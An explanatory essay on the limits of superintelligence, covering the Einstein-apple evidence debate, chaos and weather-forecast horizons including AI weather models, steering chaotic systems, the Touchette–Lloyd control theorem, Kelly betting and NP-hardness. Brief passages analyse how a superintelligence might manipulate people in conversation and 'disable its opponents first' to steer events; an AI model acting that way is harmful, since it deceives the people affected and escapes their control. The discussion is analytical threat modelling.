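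These critics are probably right that a frame contains more evidence about optics than about gravity. titotal also agreed that general relativity was a reasonable conclusion for Einstein, who already knew the laws of electromagnetism and the evidence that the speed of light is constant. An observer with three frames has to establish all of that first.

### Four ways to count the bits

The two sides often compare bit counts that measure different things. The table lists these counts separately for three uncompressed 640 by 480 pixel webcam frames at 24 bits per pixel.

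| Quantity | Estimate for the apple |
|---|---|
| Raw bits in the data | 22 million |
| Bits that bear on the question | About 8 on the size of the acceleration; effectively none on Einstein against Newton |
| Bits needed to state the theory | Perhaps under 8,000 for the equations; possibly millions with the camera, planet and apple |
| Bits needed to rule out its rivals | At least as many as the rivals save by being shorter |

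The 8-bit figure assumes that the observer initially considers any acceleration that would give a difference of up to 500 pixels in either direction, and that the frames narrow this 1,000-pixel range to about 4 pixels. Better measurements would add a few bits.

Another online challenge shows how far raw bits can exceed useful ones. Participants received a file of over a megabyte, with no information about its format, and worked out that it contained a colour image. One participant's best reported compression took about 742,000 bytes, not counting the decompressor. About 465,000 of those bytes described random noise that the challenge's author had added. The image showed a piece of bismuth, but the participant expected even a good decompressor to contain no useful model of the object, because modelling it wouldn't save enough space.

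If general relativity takes 500 bits more to state than constant acceleration, its odds relative to the simpler rule are $2^{-500}$ before the first frame and still $2^{-500}$ after the third. Seeing the apple accelerate eliminates theories in which it would hang still or fall at constant speed, but this makes general relativity and constant acceleration more likely by the same factor.

If "a hypothesis under consideration" means only that the reasoner has thought of the theory and not ruled it out, Yudkowsky's claim is true of a Solomonoff reasoner. But its prior includes every computable theory, so the claim was true before it saw any frames. A finite superintelligence might also have invented the necessary mathematics before seeing the frames, just as Riemann developed curved geometry before Einstein used it. In both cases, the frames contribute very little. If the phrase means that three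 frames would give the reasoner good grounds to prefer general relativity to simpler rules, titotal is right that they can't.

Yudkowsky's broader point, that people use data inefficiently, doesn't depend on the apple. A few well-chosen measurements can provide strong evidence. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, a result that matches one theory exactly and misses the other by ten standard errors gives 72 bits of evidence favouring the first theory. Seven independent results like that would make up for the 500 bits.

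titotal, who later extended the argument to chemistry, thinks an AI could have found the laws of physics much faster than people did from the same experiments, but not without the experiments. titotal also accepts that no real AI would be limited to a few frames of video. One that could read astronomers' published observations of Mercury would already have some of the evidence that Einstein used.

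## Chaos and the limits of prediction

Even a reasoner that knew every law of physics would need to measure a system's present state to predict its future, and its measurements would always contain some error. In many systems, small errors stay small for a long time. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead despite small errors in the moon's measured position. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially. The *prediction horizon* is the time after which a forecast is no better than a long-run average.

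### How precision buys time

We can double a number between 0 and 1, drop the whole-number part of the result, and repeat. The table shows this process for two starting numbers that differ by a thousandth.

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| Second number | 0.301 | 0.204 | 0.816 | 0.264 | 0.528 | 0.056 |

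The gap doubles at every step, and by the eighth the second number is no guide to the first.

In binary, doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left, and the rule then drops the digit that crosses the binary point. Someone who measures the first 20 binary digits of the starting number therefore loses one bit of information about the current number with each step. After 20 steps, the current number depends only on digits they didn't measure. If every starting number was equally likely, even a reasoner with unlimited computation can do no better than guess at that point.

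In general, suppose the initial error $\delta_0$ grows as

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}.$$

The rate $\lambda$ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which nearby states of the system move apart. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches $\Delta$, the horizon is

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

Errors double every $(\ln 2)/\lambda$, so $T$ equals the doubling time multiplied by $\log_2(\Delta/\delta_0)$. Each extra bit of initial precision halves $\delta_0$ and extends the forecast by one doubling time. If errors double every two days, measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely adds about 20 days to the forecast, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds about 40.

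Quantum mechanics also sets a minimum error for any instrument. If each bounce of a pinball multiplies the error in its predicted path by five, an error the size of an atom grows to more than a centimetre in 12 bounces.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

The formula allows a forecast of any length if the measurements are good enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this is not true of the atmosphere. According to the summary in Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), he used a simplified model of turbulence to show that errors in small air movements can spread to larger ones so quickly that even the largest become unpredictable after about two weeks.

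The horizon stays finite because errors grow faster at smaller scales. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from weather systems 1,000 km across to systems twice that size. Suppose also that each step lower down the scale, from 500 km to 1,000 km and so on, takes 63% as long as the step above it, a ratio from the standard theory of turbulence. An error that starts at an infinitely small scale then needs

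$$5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + \ldots = \frac{5}{1 - 0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}$$

to reach the largest systems. If the only errors are in movements of air about 2 km across, the horizon is already 13.4 days. Instruments a thousand times finer, which left errors only in movements 2 metres across, would add about three hours.

In the real atmosphere, according to research that Selz and Craig describe, tiny errors grow fastest in storm clouds, where rising water vapour condenses and releases heat. Within 6 to 12 hours the forecast clouds no longer resemble the actual ones. Waves in the air then spread the errors, which grow until they affect weather patterns across the planet.

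Selz and Craig tested whether forecasts have a finite horizon using ICON, a conventional weather model that solves the equations of physics. They ran groups of simulations from slightly different starting conditions, and counted a forecast as useful until the differences between runs reached a quarter of their final size. Reducing the initial errors to a tenth of today's level steadily lengthened the useful forecast, as the formula predicts. Further reductions helped less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on the threshold, and all the simulations began from one date in June 2021, but the same levelling off appeared at all three resolutions they compared.

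### How far ahead weather forecasts reach

Meteorologists often call a forecast useful for as long as its predicted departures from normal conditions correlate with the actual ones at 0.6 or higher. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, applied this test to AI models that learn from past weather without solving the equations of physics. For the pressure pattern about 5.5 km above the ground, their own model was useful for 9.1 days, and Pangu-Weather, an established AI model, for 9.3 days when it forecast in 24-hour steps.

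These results leave some room for forecasts to improve. Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit* describes a 2019 study that found forecasts for the middle latitudes were reliable for 9 to 10 days, and that new technology could add another 4 or 5. That gain assumes initial errors ten times smaller, which is equivalent to 3.3 extra bits of precision. This implies that errors double every 1.2 to 1.5 days. Other simulations put the limit at 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. An average of many forecasts with slightly different starting conditions can retain some skill for about 23 days, because it keeps only what the forecasts have in common.

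AI weather forecasting also shows how a limit on one method can be mistaken for a limit on all methods that use data. Researchers once estimated that forecasting from past data alone would require about $10^{30}$ years of records. AI models now learn from about 40 years of records and beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. The researchers had assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day when the whole atmosphere looked almost the same as today. Neural networks instead learn how weather patterns develop, and can apply what they learn in one region to another.

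Hassanzadeh and colleagues think AI models forecast well partly because their training data leave out small, fast movements of air. They tested this on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, learned the average effect of the fast ones without their rapidly growing errors. A network trained on the complete data behaved more like the true system, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. Errors grew faster in the version that forecasts in one-hour steps, as they should for real weather, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

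### Starting conditions chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit. They compared 732 forecasts for 2020 from the AI model GraphCast with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted each forecast's starting conditions to reduce its error. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

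After adjustment, the average squared error at ten days fell by 86%, and every one of the 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%. In 61 cases, Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting conditions to 32 days of weather, and the resulting forecasts were useful for 27.5 days by the usual 0.6 standard. They argued that no starting conditions should work for that long if small errors limit forecasts to two weeks.

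Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting conditions required knowing the outcome. Under the doubling rule, hindsight can make a "forecast" fit any outcome. Someone who measures 20 binary digits of the starting number and then watches 40 steps can fill in the next 20 digits so that the forecast is right throughout, and this change is smaller than their measurement error. GraphCast is much less flexible. Its starting conditions contained only 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they had to reproduce, so the close fit still needs explaining.

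One explanation is that the adjustments compensated for faults in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, and its error fell by at most 21%. That was on the fourth day, when GraphCast's error fell by 62%. Part of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather uses fewer of the adjusted quantities. But if the adjustments had mainly corrected the description of the atmosphere, they should have helped both models more equally.

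Selz and Craig doubt that AI models can settle the question. They introduced tiny initial errors into six models, and none reproduced the physical pattern of error growth. In some, errors always grew at the same slow rate, which would mean that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. In others, errors grew quickly at first, but only because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI models and also found that very small errors grew too slowly at first. Vonich and Hakim had suggested that small errors may affect large weather systems less than meteorologists think. If so, the slow growth would not be a fault in the models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn that disagreement with a physics-based model doesn't prove an AI model wrong.

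A later experiment weakened the original conclusion. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each period of weather. A correction with 90,112 parameters, about 0.25% as many as GraphCast has, reduced the ten-day error by 86%. The gain from better starting conditions was therefore not evidence that the starting conditions had been the problem. When they accepted changes to the starting conditions only if these also helped Pangu-Weather, the improvement in GraphCast from the starting conditions alone dropped from 79% to 31%. Vonich and Hakim now say they are uncertain whether their 30-day result shows that the atmosphere is predictable for longer than people thought.

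The two-week limit has thus survived its most direct challenge so far, though the evidence for it still comes largely from simulations. The dispute matters little for forecasts of tomorrow's or next week's weather, because errors in the initial conditions are currently large enough that reducing them would help whether the ultimate limit is 13 days or 30.

### From chaos to a limit on intelligence

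Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that some abilities have low ceilings. Their argument has five steps:

1. Any measurement of a physical system leaves some uncertainty, and part of it is impossible to remove.
2. In a chaotic system, this uncertainty grows exponentially.
3. Beyond some time, therefore, no reasoner can reliably predict the system's detailed state.
4. Intelligence is useful largely because it lets an agent predict what will happen and plan accordingly.
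5. Intelligence is therefore much less useful in dealing with chaotic systems.

The first three steps are sound for any system that is chaotic from the atomic scale up to the scale of interest. They limit detailed predictions, but Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might still predict averages and other statistics better than people do. For example, weather records show how often it rains in Paris in March, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a given day next year. But even statistics can be unpredictable if they change chaotically over time or depend on the exact state in which the system started.

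Most replies on the forum LessWrong dispute the fourth step. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay points out that people prepare for whatever weather comes, as well as forecasting it. Another says that a sensible user would ask a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

Preparation can replace only part of what prediction offers. Suppose a storm has a 30% chance of arriving and would do $100 of damage to an unprepared house, while preparing costs $20 and prevents the damage. Ignoring storms costs $30 on average, and always preparing costs $20. An owner with perfect forecasts would prepare only when a storm was coming and pay $6 on average. Always preparing therefore saves $10 of the $24 that perfect forecasts would save, and no amount of intelligence can save the other $14 if the storm is beyond the prediction horizon.

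### Steering instead of predicting

An agent can also act on the system. Expert pinball players can't predict a long series of bounces, so they try to keep the ball where the flippers can control it. One reader calls chaotic systems "steerable" because a tiny push can have a large effect later.

The doubling rule shows that steering can work far beyond the prediction horizon. A number that starts at exactly 1/3 alternates between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose an operator wants to maintain this pattern, and at each step can measure the number to within 0.001 and then nudge it by up to 0.003. After each nudge, the remaining error is at most 0.001, and the next step doubles it to at most 0.002 before the operator corrects it again. The number stays within 0.002 of its target, even though the operator couldn't predict its path ten steps ahead without intervening.

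If the operator loses contact, the error can exceed 0.25 within eight steps. The main counter-reply in the discussion is that steering a chaotic system requires continued measurement and intervention. A single nudge can guide the system for a long time only if the agent knows the state precisely enough to predict the effect. A butterfly's wings may determine whether a storm forms next month, but to cause a storm on purpose, someone would have to know which flap leads to it and account for every other butterfly. The next section covers a theorem on how much control an agent can get from a given amount of information.

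Opponents make steering even harder. One reader notes that people who observe and respond more quickly can cancel an agent's small pushes, even if they are less intelligent. They can also base decisions on random numbers that the agent can't predict or influence. Both defences fail if the agent can disable its opponents first.

An intelligent agent that can continuously watch and correct a chaotic system may still control it without long forecasts. Without that access, the agent has to rely on prediction, and is fully limited by how far ahead the system can be predicted.

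### Brains and manipulation

Heninger and Johnson are less certain about how chaos affects human behaviour. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not in others. Nobody knows whether a brain amplifies atomic uncertainty until it affects a person's decisions, or whether some stable process in between stops it. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

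They also suggest that chaos could make it much harder, or even impossible, to copy a whole brain on an ordinary computer, because a simplified model of each neuron might miss details that later change what the brain does. A reader replies that people reliably do very unlikely things, such as travelling to the moon, so their abilities must depend on processes that pick up regularities in the world. If the brain also needs chaos as a source of variety, a random number generator should work just as well. The reply seems right about building a mind with similar abilities, but it doesn't help someone who wants to copy a particular person and predict what that person will think days later.

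Another reader objects that people already manipulate each other without superhuman predictions. A fraudster who sends a million emails and gets a reply from one person in 10,000 has 100 potential victims, without needing to know in advance who they would be. Someone manipulating a single person can watch that person's reactions and adjust, like the operator in the doubling example. Precise control over years is different, and a reader suggests that a retreat in the countryside might be enough to break it if the influence needs constant renewal. Chaos may therefore protect people who can get away from a manipulator, but it offers little protection in a conversation.

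### Forecasting elections and other human affairs

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor claim that there is little room to improve on trained human forecasters, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform them at forecasting events like elections. If they are right, most of the error in good human forecasts would remain however much judgement improved.

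The *Brier score*, a common measure in forecasting tournaments, helps to separate the two kinds of error. It is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the evidence supports a probability $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the average score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

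Better judgement can reduce the first term on the right to zero. The second remains for anyone with the same evidence.

Suppose the evidence gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning, but an overconfident forecaster says 90%. Suppose also that a new poll has a two-in-three chance of raising the correct probability to 90% and a one-in-three chance of lowering it to 30%.

| Forecaster | Average Brier score |
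|---|---|
| Says 90% on the present evidence | 0.25 |
| Says 70% on the present evidence | 0.21 |
| Also sees the poll and interprets it correctly | 0.13 |
| Knows the result in advance | 0 |

Better judgement removes 0.04 from the overconfident forecaster's score, and the poll removes another 0.08. Further evidence might reduce the remaining 0.13. Only the error that remains after collecting all obtainable evidence cannot be removed.

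Researchers can estimate that remainder for weather by running a simulation twice with almost identical starting conditions. They have no comparable simulation of an electorate or a government, and no measured Lyapunov exponent for politics. Some political events may depend on chaotic processes, as when a storm keeps voters at home in a close election. Others depend on the habits of millions of people, which change slowly. Chaos theory alone therefore can't support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, which needs evidence from forecasting records.

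Tournaments can more easily refute the claim that the best human teams are near the limit of prediction than confirm it. If an AI consistently and clearly beats those teams, there was room for improvement. If it only matches them, both may be near the limit, or both may be missing the same things. Small differences can also matter. If trained people have an average error of 0.13, an AI averages 0.12 and the lowest achievable error is 0.11, the AI has removed half of the error that could be removed. When the difference between two forecasters' scores varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average gap of 0.01 reaches two standard errors after about 400 independent questions. Many political questions depend on the same few events, so a real tournament would need more.

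A tournament's rules also affect which kind of headroom it can measure. If every competitor gets the same briefing, the results can reflect only differences in judgement, and an AI that would otherwise have read a thousand local newspapers loses the advantage of that extra evidence.

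## How far information turns into control

The operator could hold the doubling number near 1/3 only by measuring it repeatedly. A theorem from control theory limits how much control an agent can get from its measurements.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A *blind policy* ignores the state of the world, while a *sighted policy* depends on it. Engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control. Earplugs work like a blind policy because they muffle whatever sound arrives. The padding in noise-cancelling headphones does the same, but the headphones also pick up the incoming sound with microphones and play an inverted wave to cancel it, which they couldn't do without information about the sound.

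### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved that each bit of information lets a controller remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what blind control could remove. Let $X$ be the state of a system before an agent acts, $A$ the action, and $Y$ the state afterwards. Then

$$\Delta H \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max} + I(X;A).$$

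- $\Delta H = H(X) - H(Y)$ is the fall in entropy that the agent's policy achieves.
- $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}$ is the largest fall that any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution of $X$.
- $I(X;A)$ is the mutual information between the initial state and the action.

For the headphones, the first term on the right covers what padding can do, and the second is the information the inverted wave carries about the incoming sound. Only information that affects an agent's actions counts, so an agent gains nothing from seeing something it doesn't act on.

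Touchette and Lloyd accept that control takes more than low entropy. A heating system that reliably freezes the house produces a predictable temperature, but the wrong one. Still, a controller that can't reduce entropy can't reliably bring an uncertain system to any chosen state.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), gave a short proof. Consider only the occasions when a sighted policy takes a particular action $a$. On those occasions it does exactly what a blind policy that always takes $a$ would do, starting from the distribution of $X$ given $a$. Its average reduction can't exceed the blind maximum, which covers every starting distribution:

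$$H(X \mid A=a) - H(Y \mid A=a) \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}.$$

Averaging over all the actions gives $H(X \mid A) - H(Y \mid A) \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}$. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the final state, so $H(Y) \ge H(Y \mid A)$. Therefore

$$H(X) - H(Y) \le H(X) - H(X \mid A) + \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max},$$

and the first two terms on the right are the mutual information.

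In the simplest example, a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller can't reduce the uncertainty about the switch's position. One that sees the switch can always put it in the down position, which removes 1 bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, each reading carries 0.53 bits of information, and the switch ends up in the wrong position 10% of the time. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits, the most the theorem allows.

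A controller can also waste information. Suppose a ship's distance from its course is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 km, and the navigator's instrument has an independent error of the same size. Its reading carries 0.5 bits of information about the distance. If she corrects by the full reading, the instrument's error replaces the original one and the ship is no closer to its course on average. If she corrects by half the reading, the standard deviation falls to 7.1 km, a 0.5-bit reduction in entropy. Touchette and Lloyd derive the best correction for any combination of drift and error.

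In a chaotic system, a controller needs information just to stop the uncertainty from growing. The operator of the doubling rule needed 1 bit per step, because each measurement had to reduce the maximum error from 0.002 to 0.001.

The theorem covers a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes similar limits for physical systems that a controller adjusts repeatedly. It also mentions that the number of signalling events limits how steady a living cell can keep the numbers of its molecules.

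### A five-bit guessing game

A computer picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings at random. A player, who may have seen some of the digits, then enters a string. If the two strings match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the entropy of the output as low as possible.

If she has seen nothing, the best she can do is enter a string other than 00000, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 with probability 2/32 and never 11111, which lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. If she has seen the first few digits, she can copy them and fill in the rest with 1s.

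| Digits seen | Chance of a match | Entropy of the output | Reduction | The theorem's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 bits | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 bits | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 bits | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 bits | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 bits | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 bits | 5 | 6 |

The blind player removes only 0.06 bits, but the limit starts at 1 bit because the theorem's baseline allows any starting distribution. Suppose the computer picks 00000 half the time and 11111 the other half. A player who always enters 11111 then gets 00000 every time, so the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0. No blind policy can remove more than 1 bit, because any fixed entry merges at most two of the computer's strings into one output. Touchette and Lloyd also proved that choosing among actions at random never improves on the best single action.

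The fifth digit carries 1 bit but reduces the entropy by another 2.83 bits. The theorem allows this because it limits the total reduction, not the reduction from each bit. The first four digits reduce the entropy by much less than the theorem allows, and the fifth makes them useful. Information can also achieve nothing, as when a player sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each one. The player never gets a match, so the output still has 5 bits of entropy.

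An onlooker can use the theorem to infer the minimum a player must know. If the entropy falls by 2.17 bits, her entries must carry at least 1.17 bits of information about the computer's string. She has actually seen four digits, and a different test gives a closer bound. If the computer picks only from the 16 strings ending in 1, the same player always gets a match and the entropy falls from 4 bits to 0, so the onlooker can conclude that she has at least 3 bits.

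The theorem would be false if it compared the player with a blind player facing the same starting distribution. Suppose a mismatch produces a random string other than 00000, and the computer flips a coin to choose between 10101 and 11111. A player who knows the result of the flip always gets a match, so the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0. The best blind player gets a match half the time and raises the entropy to 3.48 bits, so one bit of information makes a difference of 3.48 bits. The theorem's baseline is zero in this game. A blind player can always match a computer that always picks the same string, but then there is no entropy to remove. The limit for the sighted player is therefore 1 bit, which she reaches.

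### How much one bit can unlock

John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can unlock, and conjectured that the answer was at most one. In his measure of optimisation, an agent receives a random goal and acts on it, and the score is how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. An agent scores highly if it can bring about many different outcomes on demand. The measure is modelled on the *capacity* of a communication channel, which is the most information the channel can carry per use. Yudkowsky instead measured optimisation by how unlikely a good outcome was.

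The switch fits the conjecture. A blind agent can't choose where the switch ends up, while an agent that sees it can choose up or down, which is 1 bit of control.

A filter on a channel is a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose an agent can send any 20-bit number. The filter lets through either only even numbers or only odd ones, with equal probability, and replaces the rest with 0. An agent that doesn't know which kind will pass gets its number through half the time, so it sends about 10 bits on average. An agent that does know can put a message in the first 19 bits and choose the last bit to suit the filter. That one bit of observation adds about 9 bits of capacity.

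Knowing a password can have a much larger effect. Suppose a random 50-bit password protects a channel that carries a million bits. The agent enters a guess along with its message, and the message goes through only if the guess is right. An agent that knows the password sends a million bits, while one that doesn't has a 1 in $2^{50}$ chance of guessing it, so it sends about a billionth of a bit on average. Wentworth accepted that his conjecture was false.

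The Touchette–Lloyd theorem still holds here because its baseline allows the password to be fixed in advance. Suppose the far end of the channel is a memory that holds a million random bits, and the right password lets the agent overwrite them. If the password is always the same string, a blind agent that always enters it can set the whole memory to zeros, which removes a million bits of entropy. The theorem's limit for an agent with 50 bits of information is therefore 1,000,050 bits. When the password is random, an agent that knows it removes a million bits. This is within the limit, but the limit is almost useless for estimating how much knowing the password helps.

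If no outcome is worth less than zero, seeing an observation with $k$ possible results multiplies an agent's best average payoff by at most $k$, so a yes-or-no answer can at most double it. The average payoff of an agent that sees the result is the sum of $k$ contributions, one for each result. An agent that doesn't see the result can pick the one with the largest contribution and always act as if it had seen that result. It earns at least that contribution, which is at least $1/k$ of the total.

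The four-digit safe reaches this limit. With one try and no information, a burglar averages $0.20. With the code, he gets $2,000, 10,000 times as much. But if outcomes can be negative, the ratio has no limit. Someone forced to bet a million dollars on a fair coin at even odds breaks even on average, but wins a million if given the 1 bit that specifies how the coin will land.

### Locks and their builders

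dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, asked what else must be true of the world for a password to have such a large effect. dr s models the world as one string of bits, which changes according to a fixed rule. The rule is reversible, because the microscopic laws of physics do not destroy information. The string includes an action region that the agent can set, an observation region that it can read, and a target region that it wants to control.

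In this world, a lock has to swap the agent's message with the target's bits, because copying the message onto the target would erase them. The swap leaves the entropy of the whole string unchanged. The lock also uses up "fuel", which consists of bits with known values. An agent that knows the password still needs a message, fuel and a lock that works this way.

The agent must also know the rule. In a world of a million bits, specifying the position of one bit takes about 20 bits, so an instruction to swap two bits if a third is 1 takes about 60. Written out in full, the instructions for moving a long message are much longer than the message, but rules often have short descriptions. "Swap each bit of the message with the matching bit of the target" covers a million swaps, so an agent may need very little information to know both the password and the rule.

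One reader objected that whoever built the lock did most of the optimising. Suppose a single button either opens or closes a hundred doors. The builder has already reduced the possible outcomes to two, so the person at the button only chooses between them, even though pressing it seems to determine a hundred bits.

The objection is right about the button, but the user of the million-bit channel can set each bit separately, and so has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ outcomes to choose from. The objection works better as an explanation of where the power comes from. Someone with a bank password can move a fortune only because the bank has set up its accounts that way. This matters for estimating what an agent could achieve in a world without such arrangements, but it doesn't reduce what an agent can do with a password where banks already exist.

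A small amount of information can also give people a lot of control without anyone having built a system to amplify it. Naming the catalyst used to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen takes few bits, yet this knowledge lets people make huge quantities of fertiliser and explosives. It applies in every factory because it concerns a regularity in chemistry, not the state of one particular tank. Chemists had to gather much more information to discover the catalyst than anyone needs to use it.

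### From entropy to a goal

A fall in entropy can be a poor sign that an agent is getting what it wants. Suppose someone needs to go out, and rain and dry weather are equally likely. She succeeds if she goes out with an umbrella in the rain or without one in dry weather. She always fails if she stays in.

A person who always succeeds has clearly found out about the weather, but the original theorem can't show this. The weather has 1 bit of entropy, and a blind policy of always staying in already removes the whole bit, because failure is then certain and the result has zero entropy.

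A generalisation from August 2026 fixes this by measuring how far outcomes are from a goal. The goal is a probability distribution over outcomes, so it can include deliberate randomness, as when a poker player wants to be unpredictable. The policy's *loss*, $L$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the goal and the outcomes it actually produces, averaged over the states of the world. When the goal is certain success, the loss in each state is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the chance of success in that state. If $L_{\text{blind}}$ is the lowest loss any blind policy can achieve, then

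$$L_{\text{blind}} - L \le I(X;A) + \text{a correction}.$$

The correction disappears when the policy meets its goal exactly. The baseline also uses the actual probabilities of the states, not the most favourable ones imaginable.

The best blind policy for the umbrella problem is to flip a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella. This succeeds half the time in either kind of weather, for a loss of 1 bit. Always taking the umbrella fails whenever the weather is dry, so its loss is infinite. Someone who always succeeds has zero loss, so her actions must carry at least 1 bit of information about the weather.

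The same measure gives a sensible answer for the 50-bit password. Suppose the agent wants one particular message to go through. Guessing the password at random succeeds with probability $2^{-50}$ whatever the password is, so the blind loss is 50 bits. Knowing the password reduces the loss to zero, so 50 bits of information remove 50 bits of loss, whether the message is one bit long or a million.

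The loss reflects how reliably the agent achieves its goal, not how much the goal is worth. Replacing entropy with value in the original theorem doesn't help, because the baseline would then be the most that a blind agent could gain from any starting point, including one where it happens to be doing the right thing. For the safe, that gain is the $2,000 from dialing the right code. No burglar can get more than this, however much they know about the code, so the information term would never matter.

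### Kelly's gambler

Information limits gains when payoffs depend on how unlikely an outcome is. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while he can still bet on the games. The teams are evenly matched, and he can bet at even money. If the wire is always right, each result gives him 1 bit and he doubles his money by betting everything, so after $N$ games he has $2^N$ times his original capital.

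Now suppose the wire is wrong 10% of the time. Betting everything would still give the highest average winnings, but after 100 games the gambler would have only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of not being broke. Kelly instead had him maximise the long-run growth of his capital. If the wire is right with probability $q$ and wrong with probability $p$, and he bets a fraction $f$ of his money, the average number of doublings per game is

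$$q \log_2(1+f) + p \log_2(1-f).$$

This is highest when $f = q - p$, which here means betting 80% of his money. His capital then doubles an average of 0.53 times per game, which is exactly the mutual information between the wire's message and the result.

The same is true for events with more than two outcomes if the odds are fair, so that a bet on an outcome with probability $P(s)$ returns $1/P(s)$ times the stake. After receiving message $r$, the gambler does best to divide his capital among the outcomes in proportion to their new probabilities, $P(s \mid r)$. His capital then grows by an average of

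$$E\left[\log_2 \frac{P(s \mid r)}{P(s)}\right] = I(S;R)$$

doublings per bet. If the odds aren't fair but the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler can make money even without the wire, and the wire adds the same number of doublings as before. With a cut, the relationship is more complicated.

One bit is worth one doubling here because, at fair odds, the payoff is the inverse of the probability of winning. A horse with a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning pays 1,024 times the stake, so learning that it will win takes 10 bits and allows 10 doublings. A safe has no such link between information and payoff, because the value of its contents doesn't depend on the length of its code.

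Even the gambler's winnings in dollars depend on more than his information. Kelly considers a case where the gambler's wife lets him bet only one dollar a week and doesn't let him reinvest his winnings. At even money, a perfect wire would then earn him a dollar a week, however long he kept betting. If he could bet all his capital, the first bit would earn him as much as he started with, whether that was $10 or $10 million. Kelly recognised that how much an error in communication matters generally depends on things outside the channel.

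The information an agent has limits how precisely it can steer towards an outcome, but not how much that outcome is worth. The four-digit code to a safe holds 13.29 bits whether the safe contains 2,000 dollars or 2 billion.

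## What NP-hardness says and what it leaves open

The string on the door of the 40-digit safe gives the burglar all the evidence he needs to determine the code, but he still needs a fast enough way to calculate it. *Computational complexity theory* studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Its best-known idea, NP-hardness, supports a much narrower claim than the common reading that some problems are beyond any intelligence.

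### P, NP and reductions

In *satisfiability*, or SAT, the input is a formula, which is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". The question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. In the *travelling salesman problem*, the input is a list of cities and the distances between them, and the task is to find the shortest round trip that visits them all. It becomes a yes-or-no question if we ask whether there is a round trip no longer than a given length. A particular formula or list of cities is an *instance* of the problem.

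*P* is the set of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. *NP* is the set of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For SAT, the proof is a set of values that makes every clause true. Every problem in P is also in NP. The definition of NP doesn't require short proofs of "no". For example, a tour under 1,000 km proves that such a tour exists, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that always works when none exists.

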